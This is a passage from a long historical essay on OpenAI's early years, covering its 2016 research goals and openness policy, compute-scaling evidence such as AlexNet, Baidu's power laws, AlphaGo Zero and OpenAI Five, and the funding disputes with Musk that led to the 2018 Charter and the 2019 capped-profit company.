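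The two men disagreed about how hard AGI was, and Musk was clearly more worried about DeepMind, but neither proposed to beat it by buying more computers. OpenAI was competing with DeepMind for researchers, and the main cost was salaries. Musk was still worried that December, when he wrote to associates at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that OpenAI was not on a path to catch up. By then he suspected that making OpenAI a nonprofit had been a mistake, because it had weakened the sense of urgency.

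The lab's purchases in 2016 fit this picture, except that it already wanted a lot of computing power. In April Musk asked Jensen Huang to let OpenAI buy an early unit of a new Nvidia supercomputer, and Huang promised it one of the first. In September Altman forwarded a draft agreement under which Microsoft would charge $10 million for three years of computing time with a list price of $60 million. That list price came to $20 million a year, nearly five times the salary bill for the first 15 people.

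Musk wrote that the terms made him nauseous because OpenAI would have to "evangelize" Microsoft's products. He would accept donated computing time with no contract and "no certainty either way". Altman replied that they had originally wanted only spare computing time, but the team needed to know the capacity would be available. Microsoft then offered a $50 million deal that required no promotion and let either side end it at any time, and Musk agreed. He added that it would be worth far more than $50 million not to look like part of Microsoft's marketing. He probably would not have bargained like this if he had thought access to hardware would decide the contest with DeepMind.

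### A robot, a conversation and any game

In June 2016, OpenAI published its research agenda, *OpenAI technical goals* (OpenAI, 2016), signed by Sutskever, Brockman, Altman and Musk. Its first goal was to measure progress by tracking how reliably an agent could do what its user intended across many different environments. This measure is very close to Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, except that the goal is now the user's. An agent that earned a high score in a way its user didn't want would do badly on OpenAI's measure.

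OpenAI's measure was more practical than Legg and Hutter's, using tasks from OpenAI Gym, its toolkit for testing agents. Every task would present observations and accept actions in the same format, so one agent could attempt all of them. The founders called the measure a "living" metric and expected to keep changing it. Like Legg and Hutter, they left compute out of it.

The other three goals were projects. The first was to buy an ordinary robot and teach it basic housework. Researchers already had techniques for specific robotic tasks, but OpenAI thought learning algorithms could become reliable enough for a general-purpose robot.

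The second was an agent that could carry out a complex task described in ordinary language and ask questions if the instructions were ambiguous. Methods trained on labelled examples showed promise in answering questions, parsing sentences and translating. But the founders knew of no method that could hold a conversation or fully understand a document, and they expected to have to develop "new learning algorithms and paradigms".

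The last project was to build a single agent that could solve any game in the initial metric. They credited DeepMind's work as its inspiration, but the goal was more ambitious than DeepMind's Atari results, which came from training a separate network on each game. They thought that learning to play quickly and well would require significant advances in reinforcement learning and in generative models, which learn to produce data resembling their training examples.

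The lab spent a significant part of its effort on fundamental research outside these projects, because "our current ideas will not be enough to achieve our long-term goal". The founders were committed to machine learning, and *Introducing OpenAI* credits deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, with most of the field's recent success. Within machine learning, they spread their efforts widely, so the language project could have continued if reinforcement learning had stalled. No project depended on a giant training run, and the agenda doesn't mention computing power.

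Altman recalls in *Ten years* that it was difficult to work out what to work on, which suggests that the range of projects partly reflected a lack of direction. Still, trying several things at once was sensible if the missing ideas could come from anywhere. OpenAI's 2024 account of these years agrees with Sutskever's email about ideas and clusters. OpenAI was then arguing that it needed far more capital, so it had a reason to stress how much its views had changed, but the 2016 documents support its account.

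### What "open" meant

The lab's public identity also rested on openness. Brockman and Sutskever announced that OpenAI would "strongly" encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and would share any patents with the world. Because this wording encouraged publication without requiring it, the lab could still hold work back, though readers could easily miss that. Fortune (2015), for example, reported that OpenAI would make any advances publicly available.

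Altman defended openness as a safety measure. He argued that most people are good and can together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs could likewise stop an occasional bad actor. *Elon Musk and partners form nonprofit* (2015) reports that he thought this was safer than having "a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else", which might go wrong or fall into the hands of a Dr. Evil. The argument depends on the AIs being fairly evenly matched. Brockman acknowledged this a few months later, when he wrote that agents could keep a bad actor in check if they had "about the same capabilities".

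In January 2016 someone whose name is redacted from the published emails wrote to Musk that open-sourcing AI was no panacea and might even increase the danger, and pointed him to a blog post on the subject. Sutskever summarised the post's argument for the other founders. It applies if there is a *hard takeoff*, meaning that AI leaps very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and if a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one. If OpenAI had published all its science, someone unscrupulous with an "overwhelming amount of hardware" could then use it, skip the safety work and build an unsafe AI first.

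Sutskever accepted the conclusion and wrote that it would make sense for the lab to become less open as it got closer to building AI. He explained that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup". The scenario also shows a tension in the founding plan, because a lab that believed ideas were scarce was proposing to give its ideas away, and Google, with far more computers, would be among the first to use them.

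OpenAI published this exchange in 2024 as evidence that Musk had always understood that the mission didn't mean open-sourcing AGI. On this reading, growing secrecy was part of the plan from the start. Other documents support this reading. In June 2015 Altman expected an "ongoing conversation" about what to open-source. That November he planned bylaws requiring the board's consent before the lab released any technology that might endanger humanity, and he intended to mention the rule in researchers' employment contracts. In March 2016 Brockman drafted a reply to a fact checker at *Wired*, saying that the lab would give away its research in the short term but might later hold back a dangerous technology. The founders probably weren't trying to hide this possibility, since they were willing to tell a magazine about it.

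The announcement also contained a hint of this. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the text that day, including its call for AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely", and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes the same words. The copy on OpenAI's website has since been changed to read only "as possible", which removed some of the best public evidence for OpenAI's side of the argument.

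The less flattering reading is that the founders kept an important reservation to themselves. The word "safely" was the announcement's only warning that a lab named for openness expected to stop sharing its science, and it was a weak one. The courts haven't settled whether OpenAI broke its founding terms. Musk's later lawsuit failed because he filed it too late, and the jury didn't rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

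Both readings are partly right. The founders were fairly candid that they might withhold something dangerous, but less so about why they were sharing so much in the meantime. In the same sentence of his January email, Sutskever added that sharing everything was definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". When OpenAI quoted him in its 2024 argument against Musk, it ended the quotation just before those words.

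## Results and arguments that made compute look decisive, 2012 to 2019

While OpenAI's founders were recruiting people to find the missing ideas, other researchers were getting results that suggested the founders had underrated compute. Most of these researchers wanted to build systems that could label photographs or play board games, and few set out to test whether scale leads to AGI.

### From two graphics cards to 800

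The usual starting point is AlexNet, a neural network that labels photographs. Sutskever built it at the University of Toronto with Alex Krizhevsky and their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton. They trained it on 1.2 million labelled images, going through the set about 90 times. It won the 2012 contest on ImageNet, a large public image collection, by a wide margin.

Training AlexNet took five to six days on two GTX 580 gaming graphics cards. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) puts the total compute at 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, or about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. That was a lot for the time, about 200 times OpenAI's figure for DeepMind's Atari agent, which came out a year later. AlexNet's basic design, the convolutional network, dated from the 1980s. AlexNet's success suggested that this old design had needed faster hardware and more data to work well, although its builders also added some useful techniques of their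 own.

By 2016 Google was using 800 GPUs to automate part of its researchers' work, the design of neural networks. In *neural architecture search*, one network proposes the layout of another. The program trains the proposed network, tests it on images it hasn't seen, and uses its accuracy as the reward, so the first network learns to propose better layouts. Google trained 12,800 networks this way in 28 days. OpenAI estimates that this took between 22 and 31 petaflop/s-days of compute, at least 4,000 times as much as AlexNet. The best layout roughly matched the accuracy that human designers had achieved on the same small images.

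That is a modest result for so much hardware. Each of the 12,800 networks trained separately and needed only about a third of AlexNet's compute. Google's cluster was still running many small experiments side by side, although the search used them to produce one result. A lab with eight of the same GPUs would have needed nearly eight years to do the same search.

### One experiment on 256 processors

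A single training run is harder to split up. Each training step starts from the parameters that the last one produced, so the steps have to happen in order. A lab can still divide the work within a step. Each GPU takes a few images and calculates how to change every parameter, then the GPUs average these changes and all apply the result. But adding GPUs this way means more images per step, so the parameters are updated fewer times in each pass through the data. OpenAI says that the largest runs from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100 GPUs, and that diminishing returns from this kind of splitting limited the value of using more.

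In June 2017, Goyal, Dollár and colleagues at Facebook published *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, in which they trained ResNet-50, an image network with about 25 million parameters, on ImageNet. With 8 GPUs, each step used 256 images and training took 29 hours. With 256 GPUs, each step used 8,192 images, which cut the number of steps in each pass through the dataset from 5,000 to about 156. When the researchers kept the size of each parameter change the same, the network didn't learn enough in so few steps, and its error rate rose from 23.6% to 41.7%.

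They fixed this by making each change 32 times larger, so that one step could replace 32 small ones in roughly the same direction. This doesn't work at the start of training, when the network is changing too fast, so they gradually increased the size of the changes over the first five passes through the data. The error rate came back down to 23.7%, and training took one hour.

Using 32 times as many GPUs made the run 29 times faster, about 90% of a perfect speed-up, and Facebook did it with ordinary Ethernet networking. The error rate started to climb beyond about 8,000 images per step, but other researchers soon raised this limit. That November, Akiba and Suzuki (2017) reported in *Extremely Large Minibatch SGD* that they had trained the same network in 15 minutes on 1,024 GPUs, with 32,000 images per step and accuracy a little over a percentage point lower than Facebook's.

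Sutskever had this kind of engineering in mind when he wrote to Musk about competitive clusters in June 2017. Suppose one lab has 256 GPUs and another has 8. If a training run can use only 8 GPUs, the large lab can try 32 ideas in the time the small lab tries one, but it can't train a bigger network than the small lab can. A model that needs 29 months on 8 GPUs is impractical for both. Once a run can use all 256, the large lab can train that model in about a month, while the small lab still needs 29.

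Facebook's experiment didn't show that anyone should want the bigger model, however. The researchers trained the same network to the same accuracy, only faster.

### AlphaGo and self-play

DeepMind's Go programs gave labs a reason to want much larger training runs. The methods that worked for chess had not worked well for Go, because a Go player has far more moves to choose from and it's hard to tell who is winning. AlphaGo combined search, which tries out sequences of moves, with two neural networks, one that proposed promising moves and one that estimated the chance of winning. It learned first from records of strong human players' games and then by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world.

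AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in October 2017, learned without any human games, starting from random play. Before each move it searched ahead, and training then adjusted its network to predict the move the search selected and the eventual winner. Improving the network made the search stronger, which in turn gave the network better moves to learn from. AlphaGo Zero won every game of its match against the version that had beaten Lee. Two months later, AlphaZero used essentially the same method to learn chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go.

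Self-play suits a big cluster because many machines can play games at once to train a single network, and the program never runs out of training data. DeepMind used TPUs, chips Google designed for neural networks. Gwern gives OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero as 1,860 petaflop/s-days, about 320,000 times AlexNet's total. AlexNet's two graphics cards would have needed nearly 5,000 years to do that much computation.

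DeepMind's Go programs got better as people contributed less of their own knowledge of the game, which made compute look decisive. But DeepMind also changed the network and the training method, so the wins don't show how much of the improvement came from compute. Go also suits this approach unusually well, because its rules are simple enough for a computer to simulate games with little computation, and every game ends with a clear winner.

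### A power law in data

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) offered labs a way to predict what a much bigger training run would achieve before they paid for it. Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu, the Chinese search company, used roughly 50 years of GPU time to train versions of leading models for translation, language modelling, image labelling and speech recognition. They trained the models on larger and larger random samples of the data, roughly doubling the sample each time. For each sample, they looked for the best model size and measured the model's error on data it hadn't seen.

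With very little data the models could only guess. Beyond that point, the error fell as a power law:

**error = α × (amount of training data)^β**

Here α sets the overall level of error, and β, a negative number, sets how quickly error falls as data increases. Each tenfold increase in data multiplies the error by the same factor, 10^β. For image labelling β was −0.309, so ten times the data roughly halves the error. If a model got 40% of images wrong after training on 100,000 examples, it would get about 20% wrong after a million and 10% wrong after 10 million. The table shows the same calculation for the other tasks.

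| Task | β | Error left after 10 times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image labelling | −0.309 | 49% | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | −0.299 | 50% | 10 times |
| Translation | −0.128 | 74% | 225 times |
| Language, by character | −0.094 | 81% | 1,600 times |
| Language, by word | −0.066 | 86% | 39,000 times |

(The language rows measure loss and the others count mistakes, so they aren't strictly comparable.)

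Better designs lowered the curve without making it steeper. In the character models, a different optimiser, the rule that turns errors into parameter changes, reduced the error by about 5%. At that slope, a lab would otherwise need about 1.7 times the data for the same gain. A better design was therefore equivalent to a fixed multiple of data. Hestness and colleagues came close to arguing for a scaling strategy when they wrote that better designs often depend on "unreliable epiphany", whereas researchers may have more control over data and compute.

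Few people seem to have taken the Baidu paper that way. Even in 2020, after GPT-3 was published, Gwern called the scaling hypothesis so unpopular that he expected few organisations to change their research philosophies. The paper itself suggests some reasons. Most researchers already believed that more data helped, and knowing the curve's exact shape gave them little reason to change their work. For language, where there was plenty of text to train on, the curve was discouragingly flat. Reducing a word model's loss by 14% took ten times the data and a model about five times the size, and so roughly 50 times the compute.

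The paper also measured only error. No language model was yet known to have gained a surprising new ability by getting bigger. OpenAI didn't fit its own laws relating loss to compute until 2020.

### Counting the compute

In May 2018 OpenAI measured how fast the compute used in training runs had been growing, using two methods to estimate the compute for each run. The first was to count the operations in the network. An image passing through AlexNet takes 0.75 billion pairs of one multiplication and one addition. OpenAI doubled this to count single operations, tripled it to include the backward pass, and multiplied by 1.2 million images and 90 passes, which gave 0.0054 petaflop/s-days. The second was to multiply the rated speed of the GPUs by the training time, then take a third of the result because GPUs rarely run at full speed. For AlexNet this gave 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI aimed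 for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three.

The chart covered 15 well-known results, including OpenAI's own player for the video game Dota 2. Between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, the compute in the largest runs had grown more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, would have given a sevenfold increase. (The post has changed since it came out. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* quotes an earlier version with a 3.5-month doubling, an 18-month Moore's law and a twelvefold increase.)

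OpenAI attributed most of the growth to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. It thought the hardware for the largest runs still cost only single-digit millions of dollars, so there was room to spend more. It also warned against being confident that the trend would soon stop.

OpenAI's chart included only results that had used a lot of compute for their time. It therefore shows how much compute the biggest users used, but can't show that AI progress required that much. OpenAI acknowledged this and listed important results that had used very little. One was the transformer, the 2017 network design on which later language models depend. Training it took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about a twenty-thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's total.

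### What the 2018 trend got wrong

Later estimates of compute growth are lower than a doubling every 3.4 months. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) examined 121 milestone systems and found a doubling time of 17 to 29 months before deep learning and 4 to 9 months since. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that the compute used in the largest runs grew about fourfold a year over the past decade, doubling every six months. Over five years, fourfold annual growth multiplies compute by about 1,000, while a 3.4-month doubling multiplies it by about 200,000.

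Growth in training compute had already fallen far below OpenAI's trend when GPT-3 appeared, about two and a half years after AlphaGo Zero. The trend implied that training runs would by then use more than 500 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, but GPT-3 used about twice as much.

The 2018 figure may well have described the 15 results fairly, but projecting it forward was a problem. Much of the growth came from researchers moving from a couple of graphics cards to as many chips as their software could coordinate, which could happen only once. After that, compute could grow only as fast as chips got cheaper and budgets got bigger. Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute per dollar has improved about 1.5-fold a year and spending on hardware has grown about 2.5-fold, which together make nearly fourfold growth a year. Within two months of OpenAI's post, Carey (2018) questioned in *Interpreting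 AI compute trends* how long anyone could afford the old rate.

The correction doesn't make the growth small. Fourfold a year is still a millionfold in a decade.

### The Bitter Lesson

In March 2019 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, published a short essay that people still quote in favour of scaling. He claimed that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", by a large margin. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, rested this on four observations about the history of AI:

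1. Researchers often try to build their own knowledge into their programs.
2. This always helps in the short term, and they find it satisfying.
3. In the long run it stops helping and even gets in the way.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which applies more computation to search and learning.

Sutton attributed this to the falling cost of computation. Researchers plan as if they will always have the computers they have now, so adding human knowledge looks like the best way to improve a program. But slightly after a typical project ends, far more computation is available, and the methods that can use it outperform the others. He concluded that researchers should stop building in what people know about space or objects, and build in only methods that can discover such knowledge.

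Sutton's main cases are chess, where deep search beat Kasparov in 1997, and Go, where he says the same thing happened 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and deep learning then relied even less on such knowledge. In computer vision, networks that learned their own features replaced hand-designed ones.

These are good examples, but Sutton chose fields where the general method had already won. He doesn't count the fields where people tried more computation and it didn't help, so the essay doesn't show how often the lesson holds.

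Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, replied six days later in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He argued that human ingenuity had moved rather than disappeared. People design convolutional networks to recognise an object anywhere in the picture, and making a network learn this for itself would take many orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose the network's design and collect and label the training examples. Brooks added that one network had mistaken a stop sign with tape on it for a speed limit sign, which no person would do because people know that stop signs are red.

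Sutton can accept much of this. He mentions convolution himself, and he advises putting ingenuity into methods of learning rather than facts about the world. But Brooks is right that this ingenuity takes effort and that it continued to matter. Genewein and colleagues report that the compute needed to match AlexNet has fallen about threefold a year, mostly through many small improvements. By those figures, better algorithms have contributed almost as much as larger training runs.

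Brooks also objected to the cost of the hardware. He wrote that Moore's law was slowing down, and that some networks now needed so much computation that only very large companies could train them. The slowdown has mattered less than he expected, since Genewein and colleagues find that compute per dollar kept improving. His second point was plainly true, and OpenAI made much the same observation when it asked governments to fund more academic AI research. Brooks took it as a reason to look for another approach, though a company with a large cluster could see it as an advantage.

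Sutton doesn't think language models are a clear example of his bitter lesson. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he agreed that they are a way of using massive computation, but said they are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", because they learn from what people have written. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which he says would be another example of the bitter lesson.

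Patel asked why a system couldn't start as a language model and then learn from experience. Sutton replied that in principle it could, but that starting from human knowledge had always turned out badly in practice, because people get locked into it. The move from AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero fits his claim. His own essay fits it less well, since it counts deep learning's success in speech recognition as an instance of the lesson, and those systems learned from recordings that people had transcribed. It is hard to say in advance which methods the lesson favours if human transcripts count as data but human writing counts as built-in knowledge.

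The essay therefore supports a preference for general methods better than it supports a scaling strategy. A researcher who expects cheaper computers has reason to choose a method that will improve with them, but a lab that expects falling prices could wait instead of buying more computing power than everyone else today. Moore's law accounts for a sevenfold increase in training compute between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, and most of the rest came from people paying for more chips. To justify spending that far ahead of falling prices, a lab would need to know that one training run could use all the hardware and that a bigger run would predictably give better results. Facebook and Baidu had published some evidence for both in 2017, but Sutton didn't cite their work.

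## OpenAI turns to compute and outside capital, 2017 to 2019

In March 2019, the month Sutton's essay appeared, OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money, largely to pay for compute. Three years earlier, Sutskever had ranked computing clusters below ideas. Private emails from the intervening years show how he and his colleagues changed their minds. Many of the emails became public only because Musk later sued OpenAI, and each side chose what to quote.

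### A bigger cluster to find the missing ideas

On 12 June 2017 Sutskever sent Musk a progress report, which OpenAI published in 2024, and he put compute first. He wrote that "95% of progress comes from the ability to run big experiments quickly," now that researchers could spread one experiment over hundreds of processors. He didn't explain the figure, which seems to be a strong opinion rather than a measurement.

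OpenAI was training a program to play the video game Dota 2. Each experiment already used more than 1,000 processor cores, even though the program had a tiny network and was learning only a simplified version of the game. The full game would need experiments at least ten times larger. Sutskever wanted ten times as many GPUs within two months, and said that without them OpenAI couldn't complete its projects "even in theory". Musk replied the next morning that they should find the cheapest way to stop compute being a constraint.

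A month later Sutskever argued more generally, in writing, that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that take seven to ten days to train. If a run takes longer, researchers lose track of the details and can't improve on it. If it takes less time, they use a bigger model. Hardware speed, he concluded, therefore limits which breakthroughs are possible at any given time. A model that needs 100 days of training is out of reach until somebody builds a cluster ten times faster.

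Sutskever didn't think hardware would be enough. He compared it to a particle accelerator, which can't do physics by itself, though physicists whose accelerator is too small will never learn how the universe works. He still listed several missing ideas:

- how a system could use its understanding of one thing to learn another;
- how to make a system curious;
- how a system could discover underlying causes, as a scientist does;
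- how it could adapt to situations unlike its training.

The first of these had also been on his list in February 2016, but he now expected faster machines to lead researchers to the answers.

Sutskever asked for 5,000 GPUs in place of 600, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. Musk was usually giving about $20 million a year at the time, so this one cluster would have used up most of a year's donations from him. Sutskever also wanted to grow from 55 staff to 200 by January 2020, because the number of smart people trying out ideas was also a bottleneck. Spending on hardware would have to rise exponentially, but he had "reason to believe" that AGI would ultimately need less than $10 billion of hardware.

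He was very optimistic about hardware prices, and expected deep learning hardware to become ten times faster every year for four or five years, a gain of at least 10,000-fold. Google DeepMind later estimated that compute per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, or about fivefold over four years. He also wrongly predicted that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years, and that by the end of August OpenAI would completely solve the problem of adversarial examples, inputs that people design to fool a network. He was writing to ask the lab's biggest donor for money, which gave him a reason to make hardware sound decisive.

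### Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five players fight until one team destroys the main building in the other's base. Each player controls one hero. In the one-on-one version, each side has a single hero.

Sutskever thought self-play in games like this was a key path to AGI. In his June email he called it "magical" because the agent always faces an opponent of exactly its own strength and can win only by getting smarter. The best strategy can be immensely complex even when the rules are simple.

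On 11 August 2017 OpenAI's one-on-one bot beat the professional player Dendi in a best-of-three match at The International, Dota's biggest tournament. OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) reports that the bot had gone unbeaten against many top professionals that week and had learned entirely by self-play, without copying human games or searching ahead. It ran on 60,000 processor cores, according to OpenAI. A month earlier it had barely beaten the lab's best test player, and people could still defeat it by playing strangely. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) concludes that self-play could take a system from far below human level to superhuman, "given sufficient compute".

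The bot's skill was still narrow. Irpan (2017), in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*, guessed that it could play only one hero, Shadow Fiend, and only against the same hero. But on the night of the match, Musk told the other founders it was time for OpenAI's next step, writing, "This is the triggering event."

OpenAI next built OpenAI Five, a system for the full team game. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes its design. The system chose an action on every fourth frame, or about 20,000 actions in a 45-minute game, compared with roughly 150 moves in a game of Go. At each step the network received about 16,000 values, such as the heroes' positions and health, instead of the pixels on the screen. It had 159 million parameters, most of them in a layer that carries information from one step to the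 next. Five copies of the network ran at once, each controlling one hero.

Training went round a loop:

1. Thousands of processors played games, 80% of them between copies of the newest network and the rest against older versions.
2. The network estimated the rewards still to come at each step. Besides winning, rewards covered things like gathering resources, and the program subtracted whatever the other team earned.
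3. GPUs compared these estimates with what followed. If an action turned out better than expected, training made it more likely, and if worse, less likely.
4. The processors collected the updated network and went on playing.

The algorithm, *proximal policy optimization*, limits how far one update can change the network's behaviour. OpenAI had developed it before OpenAI Five, which was new mostly in its scale. At the peak, each update used nearly 3 million steps of play, with 1,536 GPUs each processing 120 stretches of 16 steps.

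Long games were supposed to be the hard part. As in the Atari agent, the discount γ on later rewards sets how far ahead the agent effectively looks:

**horizon = seconds per step ÷ (1 − γ)**

The agent's horizon, or how far ahead it weighed rewards, was about three minutes, based on steps of 0.133 seconds and a discount factor (γ) of 0.99926. When Berner and colleagues raised γ to extend a trained agent's horizon to six to twelve minutes, the agent played better. In June 2018 OpenAI acknowledged that it, like researchers generally, had believed long horizons would require fundamentally new methods, and wrote that "we haven't been giving today's algorithms enough credit". Brockman told Quartz that the team kept waiting for extra compute to stop helping, but "we never seemed to hit a wall".

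OpenAI Five beat increasingly strong opponents at Dota 2. By June 2018 it had beaten amateur and semi-professional teams in informal matches, according to The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018). That summer it beat five former professionals 2–1, losing only the game in which the audience picked heroes to favour the humans, according to PCGamesN's *Dota 2 pros beaten 2-1 by an AI*. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0.

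OpenAI then let the public play against OpenAI Five, which won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. People had abandoned 3,140 of the games it won. Excluding those games, it still won about 99%.

The version that beat OG had used about 770 petaflop/s-days of compute over ten months, some 130,000 times as much as AlexNet, though less than half of OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero. Berner and colleagues conclude that the key was to scale up compute. During the run, they had altered the network or its training more than 20 times, carrying over what it had learned each time. Their follow-up experiment complicates their conclusion, because a second agent trained from scratch with the final design used 150 petaflop/s-days, about a fifth as much, and won over 98% of its games against the original.

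So most of the compute went into a run during which the researchers were still working out how to train the agent. This is more consistent with Sutskever's July 2017 argument that fast hardware helps people find the right method than with the idea that hardware can replace the right method. Extra hardware also brought diminishing returns, at least early in training, when using eight times as much data per update made learning only about 2.5 times faster.

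OpenAI Five never mastered the whole game of Dota 2. Altman had told Musk in December 2018 that the final contest would be on "an unrestricted game", but the agent could play only 17 of the 117 heroes and relied on hand-written rules to buy items. Berner and colleagues suggest that the same methods could solve any two-team contest that a lab can simulate hundreds of thousands of times in parallel, but most problems outside games don't fit that description.

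### Compute before language models

In January 2018, OpenAI planned to use a huge cluster for self-play rather than language models. Brockman wrote to Musk that over the next three years OpenAI had to build custom AI hardware, a massive data centre and the best software team. For the software he had "a credible path (self-play in a competitive multiagent environment)", which he said Dota and AlphaGo had validated. He thought deep learning still had a small number of limitations to overcome.

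The Dota bot's sharp improvement also made people inside OpenAI worry that AGI would come sooner than they had thought, according to Altman. Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between for Musk and the lab, passed on his report in April 2018.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had since left for Tesla, went further than Brockman. In January 2018 he told Musk he strongly suspected that compute would be "necessary (and possibly even sufficient)" for AGI. He argued that the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s and that any lab could copy a published advance almost immediately. His view, stated two years before GPT-3, was close to the scaling hypothesis. His email is in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

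By December 2018 language had become more prominent. Altman told Musk that OpenAI was making fast progress on language and that he hoped for short stories and a good dialogue bot the following year, though he mentioned this after Dota and the robot hand. OpenAI had decided at least a year and a half earlier that it needed far more compute, which it then expected to use for agents in simulated worlds.

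### Money and control

In his July 2017 email, Sutskever had already noted that more GPUs and staff would require large amounts of capital. The next day, after a meeting, Brockman reported that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right early on but might not be now. Brockman and Sutskever agreed. They also discussed merging with Cerebras, a start-up that was designing AI chips. A week later Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, calling it perhaps "another reason to change course". Brockman replied that OpenAI should be a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit working on AI and hardware from 2018, and eventually a government project.

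According to Zilis's notes, by late August Brockman and Sutskever wanted to raise much more than $100 million, because the data centre alone would cost that much.

The talks failed over control. Musk wanted to be chief executive and to own more than half the shares. He also wanted to appoint four directors, with the other founders appointing three, though he said his initial control would "change quickly" as the board grew. On 15 September his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, to become the new OpenAI.

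Five days later Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk that the structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They said that OpenAI was supposed to prevent an AGI dictatorship and that they shared his fear that Hassabis could create one. They also asked Altman why he wanted to be chief executive and whether AGI was truly his main motivation. Musk replied within ten minutes that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay, and that otherwise he was a fool giving them free money to create a start-up.

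The founders went back to the nonprofit without agreeing on how much it could raise. Brockman and Sutskever hoped for hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, while Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. In November Brockman wrote in his journal that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018 and that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reproduces the entry and Brockman's notes, in which Musk warned that the $10 billion the lab eventually wanted would scare donors away. The founders were therefore more worried about paying for a long series of bigger computers than about paying for the next year's.

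In January 2018, OpenAI considered raising $10 billion by selling a new digital currency to the public. OpenAI says Musk agreed at first. By the end of the month he had rejected the plan because he thought it would destroy the lab's credibility, and he wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google".

Karpathy suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which would serve as OpenAI's "cash cow". OpenAI's researchers would help Tesla build self-driving cars, and the profits would pay for AI research on Google's scale. Musk called this exactly right, though he thought that even with Tesla, the chance of counterbalancing Google was small. According to OpenAI, its staff didn't want to work at Tesla. Musk left the board in February. The public explanation, reported in Fortune (2019), was a conflict of interest with Tesla's own AI work, but OpenAI wrote in 2024 that he had put its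 probability of success at zero.

On 26 December 2018 Musk repeated that estimate, which assumed no dramatic change in OpenAI's execution and resources. Several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough, he wrote: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." Nine days earlier Altman had told him that the lab probably had enough money for about two years, even with aggressive growth, but Musk was judging it by whether it could match Google.

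### The Charter

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, after Musk had left and before it had any investors. Altman had sent Musk a draft that defined AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable "creative work". OpenAI dropped "creative" from the published version, so the definition also covers routine work.

OpenAI prepared for the new company in its Charter, which said it expected "needing to marshal substantial resources to fulfill our mission", but would try to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders. In 2015 it had presented freedom from financial obligations as an advantage. The new wording doesn't mention investors, but the founders probably had them in mind. A few weeks before the Charter came out, Zilis had told Musk that Altman was working on a way for four or five large companies to invest, with returns capped at 50 times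 their money.

In the best-known passage, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race that left no time for safety precautions. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

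This is an unusual promise for an organisation to make, and it has several large gaps. OpenAI didn't say who would judge a rival's values or estimate its chances. If a competitor had a 60% chance of building AGI within two years but OpenAI's leaders thought it careless, they would have no obligation to help and might feel a duty to race harder. The promise also doesn't restrain competition before the late stage of AGI development, including a race to buy more computers.

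OpenAI committed itself to that earlier competition in the same document. It wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough to influence AGI's effects. Staying there would take resources, and investors would stand to lose if OpenAI later stepped aside for a rival. OpenAI's principles of April 2026 no longer include the promise to step aside, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

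### A company with a cap on profits

OpenAI (2019) announced a new company, OpenAI LP, on 11 March 2019. OpenAI wrote that it had "experienced firsthand" that the most dramatic AI systems use the most computing power as well as new algorithms. It said it would have to invest billions of dollars in compute, supercomputers and staff, and that it knew of no existing legal structure that would let it raise the money while keeping to its mission.

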